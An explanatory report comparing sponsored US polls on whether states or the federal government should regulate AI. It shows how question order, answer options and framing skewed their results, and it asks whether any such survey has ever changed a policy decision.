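Disputes over state AI laws in the United States are a good test case because both sides commissioned polls on nearly the same issue. Common Sense Media, which campaigned against stopping states from regulating AI, published *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). TechNet, a network of technology executives, wants a single national policy and published its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) in June and its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) in November. The Tech Oversight Project, which represents critics of the large technology companies, published *Majority of Americans Question Trump’s Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre, used a shorter and plainer question.

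| Sponsor | What people decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Whether a budget bill should block state AI laws for ten years | 59% opposed blocking them |
| TechNet, June | One national policy, or 50 states with their own | 71% national, then 76% when asked again |
| TechNet, November | The same | 71% national, then 75% |
| Tech Oversight Project | Whether states should be able to pass their own AI rules | Two to one in favour |
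| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Whether the federal government or states should take the lead | 52% federal, 15% states, 33% not sure |

The headline result needs to be read alongside the questions that came before it. In June, just before people first chose between national and state policy, TechNet had them react to a statement that a single national standard was important so that America could set standards for the world. Their first choice was therefore not a neutral baseline. They then answered nine more questions, most of which described problems with state laws or advantages of a national standard, before choosing again "after learning more". The increase of about 5 points therefore shows how answers change when people hear mainly one side.

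One way to check a survey statement is to write its opposite and ask whether people might agree with that too. Common Sense Media reported that 81% agreed with a statement that included the words "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Many of the same people might also have agreed that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 conflicting sets of rules. Giving each statement to a random half of respondents would show whether large majorities agree with both.

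Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. TechNet's question about national and state policies didn't let people choose "don't know" or both. In the Annenberg poll, a third weren't sure, and in Common Sense Media's, 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. Among people who took a side in the Annenberg poll, about 78% chose the federal government ($52/67$), which is close to TechNet's figures. TechNet's figures are therefore roughly right about which level of government people with a view think should lead, but they don't show that those people want Congress to stop states from acting.

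Readers should also compare a survey's summary with the wording of its questions. In its November summary, TechNet claims that most Americans think state and local authorities shouldn't set "security standards" for AI. The question was about "national security standards", which hardly anyone expects local governments to set.

Political cues can be just as leading. Demand Progress (2025) told Democratic voters that a bill to block state AI laws was "primarily being proposed by Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress", then asked whether Democratic leaders should support it. Their answers therefore partly reflect what they think of Trump.

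Readers can learn little about this from the polling firm's name, because the same firm may work for different sponsors. Morning Consult polled for both TechNet and the Tech Oversight Project. Echelon Insights polled for Common Sense Media and for NetChoice's *72% of Americans Want Regulators to Focus on Lowering Prices* (2026). The NetChoice report says that 56% of Americans oppose bringing European technology rules to the United States if it would mean losing convenient features on their devices. That question isn't specifically about AI, and it mentions a drawback of regulation but no benefit.

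Groups wary of regulation don't always find that people dislike it. *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), from the free-speech organisation FIRE, reports that 72% of Americans are at least somewhat concerned about everyday use of AI, and that people also worry about laws being used to stifle criticism of officials. A government could respond to both concerns by regulating AI while protecting speech.

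A better poll gives people the strongest arguments on both sides, then checks which views they still hold. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (CISSM, University of Maryland, 2025) found that Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals to regulate AI. Pollsters can also ask respondents at the end whether the survey seemed biased. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that, if anything, its respondents suspected a bias in favour of AI. This is useful evidence, though people who hate AI may see even a neutral survey as biased towards it.

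Testing how questions are worded cannot reveal polls that a sponsor commissioned but never published. Sponsors could deal with this by publicly registering their questions before interviews begin and promising to release every answer.

### Whether a survey has changed a decision

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a survey of preferred futures changing a law, a treaty position or a company's decision.

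Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their rules for chatbots after consulting the public, but neither consultation was about which future people wanted.

Congress twice failed to block state AI laws, and an executive order followed, according to the Institute for Family Studies. The failures in Congress were consistent with polls in which most people opposed blocking state laws. But legislators also heard from state governments, companies and campaigners, and nobody has shown that they would have voted differently without the polls. The executive order suggests that such polls don't bind a president who disagrees with them.

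The sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill announced it before Data for Progress published its poll, so the bill can't be an example of a published poll leading to legislation. The Maryland survey found majority support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, but there is no sign that this finding changed the US position.

To show that a survey influenced a decision, researchers would need a record of what decision-makers planned beforehand, what they learned from the survey, and why they changed their plans. Minutes or internal memos could provide this, while a speech that mentions a poll may only show that a politician found it convenient to cite. The lack of examples of such influence doesn't prove that governments ignore which futures people want, since pollsters have hardly ever asked people about this.
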